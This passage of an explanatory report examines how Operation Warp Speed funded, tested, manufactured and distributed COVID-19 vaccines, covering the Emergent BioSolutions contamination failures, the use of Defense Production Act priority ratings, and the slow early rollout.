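Several economists wanted a much larger programme. Before Warp Speed began, Athey and others urged the United States to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. Athey and colleagues report that a later analysis by Ahuja and colleagues supported backing 27 candidates and spending more than three times Warp Speed's $18 billion. Alex Tabarrok, one of the group, complained in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent trillions on fiscal support but perhaps only $20 billion on vaccines.

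Including long shots is expensive, though, because a uniform bonus has to be large enough to attract the weakest company. In an example from Athey and colleagues with 85% push funding, the bonus must be $33 per course to attract five candidates and $66 to attract 15.

D'Souza and colleagues argue that backing a 20th candidate is worth billions of dollars because it adds a tiny chance of saving trillions. That depends on how much failure would cost. In Athey and colleagues' example, factory capacity for one candidate costs $10 billion. If the candidate raises the chance of at least one success by 0.2 percentage points, it covers that cost only if the first success saves at least $5 trillion. Savings that large are plausible if the alternative is no vaccine, but not if it is a vaccine a few months later. The better argument for a big portfolio is that each additional successful vaccine adds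 usable factory capacity. Ahuja and colleagues count the doses from every vaccine that works, so in their analysis a second or third success also speeds up vaccination.

### How the six turned out

Three of the six vaccines, from Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, were in use in the United States by the end of April 2021. US regulators did not authorise Novavax's until 2022, and they never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's, although AstraZeneca's was widely used elsewhere.

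Of the three vaccine technologies, only protein vaccines had a long record, but the two protein candidates were the slowest. A planner who had relied on that technology alone would have waited longest for a vaccine. In January 2021, Sanofi and GSK had not yet started phase 3 trials. Novavax had, but it told GAO in early February that it was still scaling up and validating its manufacturing.

Four of the six vaccines were authorised, many more than the average of about 1.4 successes that Ahuja and colleagues' figures imply for the best six candidates. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated the chance of success or how closely the candidates' outcomes were linked. One pandemic isn't enough to tell which, because linked candidates tend to succeed together as well as fail together. The researchers' definition of success also required reaching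 large-scale production quickly, and only Pfizer and Moderna clearly did that.

Having more than one successful vaccine proved useful. When officials later restricted some of the non-mRNA vaccines because of extremely rare side effects, the country had others to rely on.

### How the trials went faster

Companies saved time at nearly every stage of testing, starting with the animal studies. Vaccines made with the same technology have much in common, so safety results for one are evidence about the next. FDA guidance from June 2020 let companies use such results where the science and the law allowed. One company told GAO that it had more than ten animal toxicology studies on its technology, none of which had raised a safety concern, so it went ahead without first running new ones for COVID-19.

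Some companies also used animal studies that did not follow good laboratory practice, federal rules meant to ensure reliable data. One company said it could not run the efficacy studies to that standard because the secure laboratories it needed were in short supply.

Companies also saved time when choosing a dose. One told GAO that instead of looking for the smallest effective dose, it chose one that people could tolerate and that had the best chance of working, knowing that it might be higher than necessary. This was sensible for a single company in a hurry, but when vaccine is scarce, using more than necessary in each dose means fewer people can be vaccinated. Athey and colleagues point out that if half the active ingredient worked nearly as well, the same factories could supply twice as many people.

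Companies then overlapped the trial phases. Some combined phases 1 and 2 in a single trial, and every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before its phase 1 trial had finished. They could do this because researchers get early safety and antibody results from a phase 1 trial long before they stop following its volunteers. Researchers had also overlapped trials during an earlier Ebola epidemic in Africa.

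The gaps between phases also shrank. The company that cut its review of phase 2 data from six months to three weeks would normally also have met the FDA to discuss its plan before starting phase 3. That change saved it about five months. The programme was preparing for phase 3 trials while companies were still applying to start phase 1, so that testing sites would be ready. D'Souza and colleagues say the FDA once turned a letter into formal guidance in two weeks, which typically takes a year.

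The companies kept the main safeguards. All six ran early safety tests in small groups of people, studied immune responses in animals, and exposed vaccinated animals to the virus to see whether they were protected. Pfizer and Moderna completed the phase 3 analyses that the FDA needed, which showed about 95% efficacy. GAO concluded that development had generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations.

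People mostly gave up long-term information. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines when researchers had followed participants for a median of about two months after their second dose. A full licence application normally includes at least six months of safety data. The FDA reasoned that most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination.

Some risks were too rare for the trials to reveal. Early monitoring found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, or about one in 90,000. A trial with tens of thousands of participants might easily have had none. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. A longer trial of the same size would probably not have revealed this risk.

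### Building factories before the results

A vaccine that passes its trials is of little use until a factory can make it in quantity. Bown divides manufacturing into two stages, which usually happen in different plants. The first makes the drug substance, the active part of the vaccine. The second turns it into a finished product and seals it into vials. For each stage, the company has to find a plant, install equipment, train workers and show regulators that the process gives consistent results.

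Companies normally wait for phase 3 results before paying to prepare a factory. Preparing it during the trial saves either the preparation time or the time left until authorisation, whichever is shorter. If the factory takes six months and authorisation is three months away, the first large supplies arrive after six months instead of nine. If authorisation is only one month away, starting early saves only a month. To save much time, at-risk manufacturing therefore has to begin well before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

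The first task was to find manufacturing space, since other products were already using most of the country's vaccine factories. BARDA helped one company find an extra manufacturing partner, and Army engineers oversaw factory expansions. By January 2021, five of the six companies had begun commercial-scale production.

Companies also made doses while the trials were running, so they could ship some as soon as the FDA authorised the vaccines. But these stockpiles were small compared with demand. By 31 January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they were due to provide by the end of March. Most of the value of the early spending came from having factories that could keep producing.

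If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would bear most of the cost of its unusable doses and equipment, except at Pfizer, which had refused push funding.

Ahuja and colleagues estimated what the early building was worth to the United States by comparing three levels of at-risk capacity:

| Capacity built before approval | Courses | Vaccination complete | Benefit compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | October 2021 | – |
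| Actual | 450 million | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| Recommended | 1.05 billion | March 2021 | $557 billion |

The $390 billion is the value, in lives and economic output, of the three months between July and October. Building more than twice as much capacity would have added only another $167 billion. One reason is that the first doses do the most good. Athey and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating the first 20% of a population brings 80% of the reduction in deaths, if the people most at risk are vaccinated first.

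The $390 billion is a forecast from early 2021, and it could be too low or too high. The economists assumed that treatments and other measures would have halved the pandemic's harm by the time vaccines arrived, which biases the figure downward because, as they later said, the assumption was too optimistic. They also assumed that all the harm would end once 70% of people had been vaccinated. New variants soon made that unrealistic, so this assumption biases the figure upward. The figure also covers all the early capacity for vaccines that won approval, including what Pfizer built with its own money, so it measures the value of building early rather than of government funding. Still, even a tenth of $390 billion would be about twice the $18 billion that Warp Speed is usually estimated to have spent.

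### The failure at Emergent BioSolutions

Paying for a factory early does not ensure that it will work. On 24 May 2020, HHS awarded $628 million to Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer whose Bayview plant in Baltimore was to make drug substance for COVID-19 vaccines. About $542 million of this paid only to reserve space at Bayview and two other Emergent sites, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021).

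The government paid more than $27 million a month whether or not Emergent made anything. If Emergent made vaccine for the government, the fee counted towards the bill, but unused capacity did not carry over to later months. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservations cost the company very little and had helped raise its profit margins. The Trump administration also recommended the plant to Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, which signed manufacturing contracts with Emergent for $482 million and $174 million.

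Inspectors had already found serious problems. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) and the earlier findings describe a series of warnings:

- 1 April 2020: BARDA found "substantial evidence" that the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice, the federal standard for making medicines.
- April 2020: the FDA found poorly trained staff and inadequate separation between areas to prevent contamination and mix-ups.
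- June 2020: the FDA told Emergent that its response was deficient and that the plant was not ready for commercial production.
- June 2020: Warp Speed's own manufacturing adviser, Carlo de Notaristefani, rated the staffing and compliance risks as significant. Bayview had mostly done research and development for more than eight years.
- June 2020: Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca both found weak contamination controls in their own audits.
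- June to July 2020: BARDA inspected again and recorded three "critical" problems, including poor control of microbes.

Emergent's head of manufacturing privately agreed. When asked in June whether the quality department had room to improve, he replied that this was "a huge understatement". Even so, Emergent began making commercial batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July. When the FDA returned in September, the plant still did not meet the standard.

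In October and November 2020, Emergent scrapped seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because of microbial contamination, which AstraZeneca's experts blamed partly on poor cleaning. In December, Emergent lost about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to contamination and an equipment failure. In February 2021, Emergent employees took warning tags off two containers of that vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put them back the same evening. An outside consultant wrote that the employees seemed to have done this "to avoid drawing attention".

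On 5 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson's quality tests flagged a batch that Emergent had made. Further testing showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it. The incident affected up to 15 million doses. Emergent told HHS three weeks later. In April, the Biden administration permanently ended production of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Emergent's Bayview plant. It paused production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine there on 16 April, and production resumed on 11 August.

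Emergent blamed the sudden move to full-scale production of two vaccines in a plant that had never run at full capacity. Using one plant for both also undid some of the benefit of backing several candidates, because poor management there could spoil both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The economists' calculation groups candidates by technology and has no separate term for a shared factory. Fortunately, neither Pfizer nor Moderna relied on Bayview.

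The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis counted nearly 400 million destroyed doses by May 2022. About 240 million were lost to poor quality control in late 2020 and early 2021, and another 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired in quarantine. The other 90 million came from batches that Emergent made after the plant reopened. In August 2022, the subcommittee added 135 million, for a total of about 525 million (*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions*, 2022). These totals include batches that Emergent abandoned partway through production, so many of the "doses" never reached a vial. The FDA did release about 180 million doses' worth of vaccine made before the shutdown, after tests showed that it was safe.

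Democratic staff wrote these accounts of a contract that a Republican administration had signed, but most of their evidence comes from inspection records, company emails and interviews. Why officials went ahead despite the warnings is less clear. Vaccine factories were scarce, so they may have thought a flawed one was better than none. Peter Marks of the FDA said the agency had wrongly assumed that Emergent's manufacturing experience would be enough. Kadlec, whose office awarded the contract, said nobody had told him about the inspectors' findings beforehand. He had earned at least $360,000 as a consultant to Emergent before joining the government, which made the award look worse.

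The contract required Emergent to keep the plant ready to make vaccines to the federal standard, so officials had grounds to act sooner. They kept paying the full reservation fee until after the contamination in March 2021, when HHS began to withhold most of it. HHS ended the contract that November, having paid Emergent $330 million. It cancelled for the government's convenience rather than for Emergent's failure to perform, to avoid a long legal fight, and it did not ask for any money back.

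## Putting government orders first under the Defense Production Act

A vaccine factory also needs materials, and in 2020 manufacturers around the world were trying to buy the same ones. Many plants grow cells in large disposable plastic bags that line tanks called bioreactors, then purify what the cells make with special filters. Staff at one COVID-19 vaccine plant told GAO that they had trouble getting reactor bags, reagents and certain chemicals. They waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had typically shipped within one week before the pandemic.

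The Defense Production Act let the government put vaccine orders ahead of a supplier's other work. Congress passed the law during the Korean War and later widened it to cover emergencies such as natural disasters. The military places an estimated 300,000 priority orders a year under the law. But Bown notes that before the pandemic most vaccine companies, their suppliers and even health department officials knew little about it.

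### How a rated order works

The law has two priority ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must put a DO order ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order ahead of both. DX ratings need cabinet-level approval and are rare. In 2018 only 13 defence programmes had one, including the Minuteman III nuclear missile and Air Force One. The vaccine contracts had DO ratings.

The detailed rules for medical products are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024), which matches Bown's account of the 2020 rules on the main points. Under these rules, an order for bioreactor bags would work like this:

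1. The government adds a DO rating to its contract with a vaccine company.
2. The vaccine company hires a contract manufacturer to make the vaccine and puts the same rating on that order.
3. The manufacturer orders bags from a supplier, again with the rating. The order must include a signature, a statement that it is for national defence and a specific delivery date. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
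4. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order, but an emergency order can require an answer within hours.
5. If the supplier can't otherwise deliver on time, it must delay its unrated orders, even if that means diverting bags that are ready to ship to someone else.
6. The supplier puts the rating on its own orders for plastic film and other parts, and so on down the chain.

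Captain Brian Durant, the Navy officer who led manufacturing for Operation Warp Speed, trained companies to do this. In *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, he described following a supply chain from the vaccine down to the maker of a custom screw for one machine.

Suppose the supplier makes 100 bags a week and already has unrated orders for 1,000. A new order for 200 bags would normally arrive in weeks 11 and 12. If it has a DO rating and is due in two weeks, it takes all the bags from the first two weeks. Every other customer then waits two weeks longer, because the rating doesn't increase the supplier's output.

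A rating gave an order priority for existing supplies, but it did not determine what scientists researched. The companies had already chosen their vaccines, and the ratings helped them get materials for production. The law also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not have used a rating to make a scientist take a job.

Companies could not use ratings to order more than they needed or to request delivery earlier than they needed it, and they needed separate permission to use a rating for production equipment. They could use ratings only for the US government's doses, so a company that was also making vaccine for other countries had to buy the materials for those doses as an ordinary customer.

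### When a supplier can refuse

A supplier can turn down a rated order if it doesn't supply the item, if the customer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if the customer is someone other than the government and makes the item itself. If the supplier can't deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but it can't use promises to customers with unrated orders as a reason.

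According to Bown, suppliers had to accept rated orders only up to the amount they had provided in the previous two years. The regulation's wording is narrower, applying the two-year rule only to goods that a company makes or buys solely for its own use. If the company has sold none of those goods in the past two years, it can refuse rated orders for them. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to roughly the amount it sold. On that reading, a firm whose business is selling bags has no two-year limit, but it still can't deliver more than it can make.

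A supplier must also refuse a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted. This mattered because all six vaccine companies had DO ratings by the end of 2020. The ratings put Moderna ahead of a company making eye drugs, for example, but not ahead of Novavax. When two DO orders conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, it asks the government for help.

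Officials therefore had to do some of the rationing themselves. In January 2021, the head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said his company was in almost daily contact with "colonels and majors" and the drug companies about who should get which materials. Bown doubts that officials could do this efficiently, since they did not know which vaccines the FDA would authorise.

Something similar had happened with meltblown fabric, which is used in both masks and ventilators. More than ten companies with priority ratings tried to buy it at the same time, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a review of how agencies used the Defense Production Act. Health officials had to help them find other suppliers and ways of making the fabric. Agencies then began meeting to discuss such effects before issuing ratings. In one case, they considered whether putting hospitals first for liquid oxygen would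 leave too little for water treatment plants and rocket launches.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the government can also ask a court to order it to comply. The Act also protects suppliers from damages if they break a private contract to fill a rated order, even if a court later strikes down the rule they followed.

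### How officials used the ratings

Most of the vaccine companies signed their purchase contracts before they got ratings. The table shows when each company's rating began and ended, based mainly on Bown's list of contracts.

| Company | DO rating added | Rating removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 8 September 2020 | – |
| Novavax | 10 September 2020 | 4 June 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 21 September 2020 | – |
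| AstraZeneca | 28 October 2020 | 4 June 2021 |
| Sanofi/GSK | By the end of 2020 | 4 June 2021 |
| Pfizer | 22 December 2020 | – |

The published totals differ because they count different things. DVIDS reported on 31 December 2020 that companies had received 18 ratings since August. GAO repeated that number in February 2021 and described the ratings as supply contracts for vaccine companies. But DVIDS's list of 16 companies also includes makers of COVID-19 treatments, such as Regeneron and Eli Lilly, and the medical distributor McKesson.

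In a later review, GAO counted 73 contracts and orders that agencies rated between March 2020 and September 2021: 17 for vaccines and treatments, 20 for vaccine supplies such as syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment, 25 for masks, ventilators and similar equipment, and 11 for COVID-19 tests. The two vaccine categories came to 26 by the end of 2020, more than the officials' 18, partly because GAO started counting in March. Neither count includes the orders that companies then placed with their own suppliers.

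Vaccine manufacturers told GAO that the ratings helped them keep a steady flow of supplies. One also warned that ratings could reduce the supply of other important medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. It's hard to say how much time the ratings saved, because neither the Trump nor the Biden administration published the ratings' exact terms. The federal contracts database had no field for ratings, and in November 2020 GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) recommended that agencies show clearly which COVID-19 contracts had them.

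### Pfizer's change of mind

Pfizer, which had turned down development money, also refused a priority rating when it signed its first contract in July 2020. It needed one less at the time because it used its own American plants, where it had made room by moving production of some older medicines to outside manufacturers. But it still had to buy materials from suppliers that also served companies with ratings.

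Pfizer's deliveries soon fell behind. NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021) reports that the contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020, and in late summer Pfizer expected to deliver 50 million. By early December it was forecasting 22 million, and it released only 16 million by the end of the year. A Pfizer spokesperson said the raw material supply chain had taken longer to expand than expected and the trial results had come somewhat late.

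In mid-December, Pfizer chief executive Bourla publicly asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to relieve "critical supply limitations", as O'Donnell and Spalding reported for Reuters. He and the officials disagree about why Pfizer didn't already have a rating.

Mango wrote in his book on the programme that Pfizer complained about not having a priority rating but for a long time would not answer officials' questions. His team suspected that Pfizer wanted to use a rating to make doses for other countries, which the law often prohibited. According to the extracts in Endpoints News' *How Operation Warp Speed clashed with Pfizer in the early days* (2022), Pfizer met the law's requirements only when it ran short of materials and spare parts. Mango called this the only problem in the programme's 18 uses of the law.

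By Pfizer's account, the government was slow to help. The Independent's *Biden to invoke Defense Production Act to speed up Covid vaccine rollout* cites a New York Times report that the company asked for help with supplies in September and got no response. In Citeline's *Pfizer's Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed*, Bourla suggested that officials may have put obstacles in Pfizer's way, or been in no hurry to remove them, because the company had refused their money.

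Officials did favour the other companies over Pfizer. Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, told Fortune (2020) that all the vaccine companies used the same materials, and that the government had got priority for those that agreed to work with it on research. This seems fair to companies that had accepted government oversight, but it may have been bad for public health. Pfizer's vaccine was the first the FDA authorised, yet until late December Pfizer's orders for materials ranked behind those for Sanofi's vaccine, which had not started phase 3 trials. Bown thinks the other companies' priority may have contributed to Pfizer's shortages.

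The rating then became part of the negotiations over Pfizer's second contract. Officials offered help with supplies if Pfizer would deliver another 100 million doses by the second quarter of 2021, according to Citeline's *Operation Warp Speed Angles For Greater Role In Pfizer COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing*. Azar also said he might use the law to make sure the country got enough doses (Fox Business' *White House threatens to use Defense Production Act*).

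Pfizer and the government signed the contract on 22 December. It gave Pfizer a DO rating for raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies, which reportedly improved the company's access to about nine specialised products. In February 2021, the Biden administration extended the rating to pumps for filling vials and to filtration units. By the end of that month, Pfizer had supplied 48 million doses from its American plants. The rating was only partly responsible, because Pfizer's production process was also improving. It also came too late to prevent the shortfall in 2020.

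### The patients who lost their medicine

Catalent, a contract manufacturer, filled vials with vaccines for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson at its plants in Indiana. It also filled vials of Tepezza, Horizon Therapeutics' drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes, double vision and sometimes loss of sight. Tepezza was the only drug the FDA had approved for the disease.

On 17 December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced that Catalent had cancelled production slots guaranteed by contract, because the government had ordered Catalent to put vaccines first. Fierce Pharma reported then that it was unclear which company's vaccine had taken the slots. Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

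About 2,000 people were taking Tepezza in the third quarter of 2020, and they may have gone without it for more than four months. *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes one of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota. She had received six of her eight doses when the supply ran out. By the end of March 2021 her vision was blurring again, and she had stopped driving on freeways. The FDA approved larger-scale production of the drug on 30 March, and supplies resumed in April.

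Catalent might have dropped Tepezza even without a rating. *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem* (Bollyky and Bown, 2021) reports that IDT Biologika, a German contract manufacturer, delayed other companies' products, including an experimental dengue vaccine, to bottle COVID-19 vaccines. It does not attribute the delays to any government order. When demand is that high, a manufacturer has good commercial reasons to put pandemic orders first. But one that does so voluntarily normally has to settle with the customers it lets down or risk a lawsuit. Under the Defense Production Act, Catalent had no choice, and Horizon could not claim damages from it for obeying.

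Putting the vaccine first was probably still worth it, because a plant that fills vials for a pandemic vaccine can protect millions of people, and Tepezza's patients got their drug back within months. However, the officials who ordered it may not have known what it would disrupt. Gregory Gillette, the programme's senior lawyer, said they approved a rating only after fully understanding its indirect effects on other companies and products. That is hard to reconcile with 2,000 patients losing the only approved drug for their disease at short notice. Bown reports that nobody knows how many other private contracts companies broke because of the law.

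### Why the shortages lasted

Ratings gave the most urgent factories what they needed by moving them ahead of other customers, but they did not increase the supply of bags. In May 2021, ABEC, which makes bioreactors and bags, said that new orders took 16 to 18 weeks and that many customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months for bags.

Bown argues that the ratings may even have made the shortages worse. In an ordinary shortage, customers offer more money, and the higher prices give suppliers a reason to build new production lines. But a supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. If suppliers expected the ratings to last and the price was too low to pay for a new line, they had less reason to build one.

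The argument is sound in theory, but the effect may have been small. The rule still lets a supplier raise prices for all its customers. Several large suppliers also announced expansions in late 2020 and 2021, including a $114 million investment by Pall, which makes filters and other equipment. Apart from the ratings, suppliers were cautious because they expected demand to collapse after the pandemic, perhaps before a new production line had paid for itself.

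The vaccine companies also caused some of their own difficulties. AstraZeneca planned to use the same equipment and materials in all 20 plants making its vaccine around the world. This helped keep the vaccine consistent but left the plants dependent on the same few suppliers. Bown thinks shortages were one reason the plants began production at different times and made very different amounts.

The direct remedy was to pay suppliers to expand. In October 2020, the government gave $32 million to Cytiva, which supplied many of the vaccine companies with bioreactors, mixing bags and the liquids in which cells grow. It also funded makers of glass vials, syringes and needles. Bown thinks the money for Cytiva was probably too little, but officials could not easily have known what else to pay for. Nobody had made an mRNA vaccine on a commercial scale, so in early October officials had little basis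 to predict a shortage of the fatty particles that carry the mRNA. They may also not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until the company accepted a rating in December.

Few other governments subsidised vaccine supplies. In hindsight, the United States would have done better to combine its early ratings with much larger payments to suppliers, because ratings work immediately but new production lines take months to build.

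### Accusations of an export ban

Many suppliers to American vaccine factories also sold to factories abroad. Indian or German manufacturers usually could not get an American priority rating, so their orders could move back in the queue without explanation.

Few people abroad objected until February 2021, when the Biden administration publicised its help for Pfizer. Foreign manufacturers then began to accuse the United States of blocking exports. In April, Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, asked Biden on Twitter to "lift the embargo of raw material exports". The heads of CureVac in Germany and Biological E in India made similar complaints. A few weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called on the United States to stop banning exports of vaccines and their ingredients.

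The United States did not ban exports of vaccine ingredients, as trade data later confirmed, but its government explained itself badly. On 22 April, a State Department spokesperson who was asked about the supposed export controls defended the effort to vaccinate Americans, which sounded like an admission that the controls existed. Tim Manning, Biden's supply coordinator, did not say publicly that using the Defense Production Act "doesn't mean an export ban" until after China had publicised its own medical shipments to India. He described the American government as just one client of the raw material suppliers.

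This was true, but it left out that the client could legally have its orders filled before the others. For a foreign factory waiting for bags, it might not have mattered much whether a ban or a rated order caused the delay. The complaint about finished vaccines was better founded. Bollyky and Bown report that, until about April 2021, the government required companies to supply hundreds of millions of doses to the United States before they exported any from American plants. Bown believes that uncertainty about when exports would be allowed encouraged companies to build separate supply chains abroad. That spread production more widely but kept the American plants smaller.

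Bollyky and Bown argue that the ratings were mostly a scapegoat. The world needed about ten billion doses of new vaccines, so there would have been shortages whatever the United States did. They also doubt that the ratings explain the Serum Institute's problems. The bags it needed for Novavax's vaccine were scarce everywhere, and no regulator had yet authorised that vaccine. The ratings may even have helped the institute make AstraZeneca's vaccine. In late April, the White House sent it special filters, which an American manufacturer of that vaccine had presumably obtained with its rating.

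Secrecy made the accusations easier to believe. Because the government didn't say which materials its ratings covered, any company that missed a delivery could blame the United States, and outsiders couldn't check. Bollyky and Bown add that the uncertainty encouraged companies to hoard supplies they might lose to a rated order.

On 4 June 2021, the government removed the priority ratings from its contracts with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. Bown says the international dispute contributed to the decision. The concession was also easy to make, because the FDA had authorised none of the three vaccines and the country had plenty of doses from Pfizer and Moderna. Those two companies and Johnson & Johnson kept their ratings. Foreign factories no longer had to wait behind the other three companies' American orders, but the change did not increase the supply of bags and filters. Later that month,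 Bollyky and Bown expected suppliers to need several more months to catch up with demand.

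## What the military did in factories and in distribution

A priority rating is of little use unless someone knows which part is missing, who makes it and which factory needs it first. Military staff did much of that work. A chart of the programme from July 2020, obtained by the health news site STAT, showed that about 60 of roughly 90 leaders came from the military. Many of them had never worked in health care, but their main jobs were to get factories running and to move the finished doses.

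### Officers inside the plants

Operation Warp Speed helped equip or expand more than 20 factories (NPR counts 23, Fierce Pharma 27). Things often went wrong. The health official Paul Mango told NPR about equipment that arrived broken and pipes that ran in the wrong direction.

The Army put logistics officers, who became known as the "iron majors", in the vaccine plants. According to DVIDS, they looked for obstacles, suggested solutions and called headquarters when they needed help. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that supply managers in the plants sent the programme's leaders daily updates in the autumn of 2020. In one case, a supplier warned Emergent that critical parts for a new bioreactor at its Baltimore plant would not arrive until November or December. Emergent asked for help, and officials working with the programme took up the delay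 with the supplier, according to BloombergQuint's *Inside Operation Warp Speed's $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine*.

Headquarters could see more of the supply chain than any one company could. Hepburn, of the defence department, told American Affairs that Sanofi and Pfizer each knew their own supply chain but not the overall one. His colleagues spent the summer of 2020 mapping the entire chain, and BARDA's experts worked with the six companies to list the critical supplies they had in common.

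This helped when accidents threatened the supply of one raw material. A fire at an American plant delayed deliveries by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign plant forced production to move to another country. According to GAO, officials tracked shipments from the remaining foreign sources and judged that the vaccine companies had enough in stock to continue production.

Officials had no one stationed in Pfizer's Michigan factory and, by the company's account, visited it only three times in 2020. On 10 November, Azar said on television that Pfizer would deliver about 20 million doses a month from the end of that month. NPR found that the company was already more than a month behind. Mango says Pfizer concealed the truth, while Pfizer says it was fully transparent. Either way, an officer who worked in the factory every day would probably have noticed the delay.

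### Building, transport and borrowed staff

The Army Corps of Engineers, which manages large construction projects for the government, oversaw the factory expansions. It assessed one plant and supervised a project there that added two vaccine production suites. It also oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, some of them with makers of glass vials and of the liquids in which cells grow. Its engineers checked contractors' work, helped companies get state and local permits, and pressed suppliers to ship equipment sooner.

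One of the companies they visited was SiO2 Materials Science, an Alabama company that makes vials from a mix of glass and plastic and had a $143 million federal contract. Its president, Laurence Ganti, told American Affairs that he had expected the government to slow things down and was shocked by its speed. His surprise is believable, though the contract gave him a reason to speak well of the government.

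Some equipment had to come from abroad. When American plants needed 2,000-litre vats, a Swiss producer had spares but said shipping them would take six weeks. Fierce Pharma reports that Perna offered military aircraft instead. A flight like that saves weeks only if nothing else is holding up production. Officials also worked with the customs service to clear equipment faster, and with the State Department to speed up visas for the foreign technicians often needed to install and certify it.

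The plants were short of skilled workers too. GAO reports that the programme asked for 16 defence staff to serve as quality controllers at two plants, one of them Emergent's, until the companies could hire their own. The staff at Emergent were due to leave in mid-February 2021 but stayed until mid-April because the company was still recruiting. Filling these vacancies evidently did not fix the plant's management. While the defence staff were there, Emergent's employees hid warning tags from inspectors and Johnson & Johnson discovered the contaminated batch.

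Two vaccine companies told GAO that they sometimes had to report the same information to several agencies, or to several groups within one agency, and could not tell who was responsible for decisions. They said coordination improved over time.

### How a dose reached a clinic

Once the FDA had authorised a vaccine, a dose travelled like this:

1. The manufacturer tested each batch and released the doses that passed.
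2. Each week, federal officials divided the available doses among 64 jurisdictions (the states, territories and a few large cities) and several federal agencies. At first, each jurisdiction's share depended on its adult population.
3. The jurisdictions decided which hospitals, clinics and pharmacies should get the doses, and ordered them.
4. McKesson, a medical distributor under contract to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), packed Moderna's vaccine. Pfizer's needed ultracold storage, and Pfizer shipped it through its own network. FedEx and UPS carried the boxes.
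5. Local staff gave the injections and reported them to the jurisdiction, which passed the data to the CDC.

Perna wanted to know where every vial was, every day. His main tool was Tiberius, a database that combined information from the vaccine companies, the jurisdictions and other sources. States could use it to see how many doses they could order that week and how many they had already ordered. Tiberius cost about $32 million a year to run, according to GAO. Ten military officers also worked at the CDC to help with allocation (Simunaci, *Operation Warp Speed technology, expertise help determine vaccine distribution*).

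Second doses made the job harder because people needed the same brand both times. If someone went to a different clinic for the second dose, its database might have no record of the first. The U.S. Army's *Defense experience, capabilities further 'Herculean' Operation Warp Speed efforts* describes a data link that the programme was testing to connect these databases.

Under a separate arrangement, the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens sent staff to nursing homes to vaccinate residents and workers. Residents were among the people most likely to die of COVID-19, and many could not easily travel to a clinic.

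The shipping itself went well. American Affairs reports that 99% of the vaccine arrived on time and at the right temperature.

### The slow start

Far fewer doses arrived than officials had promised. The first contracts projected 55 million from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of 2020. In November, Azar said there would be 40 million, according to the watchdog group American Oversight, and officials later cut the target to 20 million. About 14 million had gone out by 31 December.

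Most of those doses had not yet been given. The first row below comes from GAO's *Vaccine Distribution, Supply Chain, Testing Still Present Challenges in Federal Pandemic Response* (2021), and the others from CDC data that American Affairs and GAO cite.

| Date | Doses distributed | Doses given | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | 12.4 million | 2.8 million | 23% |
| 15 January 2021 | 31.2 million | 12.3 million | 39% |
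| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82% |

The December figure is probably too low, because injections could take four or five days to appear in the CDC's data and vaccination had been going for only 16 days. But that lag is too short to explain why more than half the doses were still unused in mid-January. Second doses can't explain much of the December gap either, because federal officials said they were holding those back themselves.

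In the first weeks, the country received doses faster than it administered them. Pfizer's missing doses probably reduced early vaccinations by less than their number suggests, since many would have sat in freezers with the other unused doses. NPR likewise doubts that the country could have used all 55 million doses by the end of the year.

### Perna's apology

Bad forecasts made it harder for states to use the doses they had. In the week after the first shipments, some states learned that their next delivery of Pfizer's vaccine would be little more than half the original estimate, and nobody told them why. Governors complained publicly. Pfizer added to the confusion by announcing that it had millions of doses in its warehouse and was waiting for the government's instructions.

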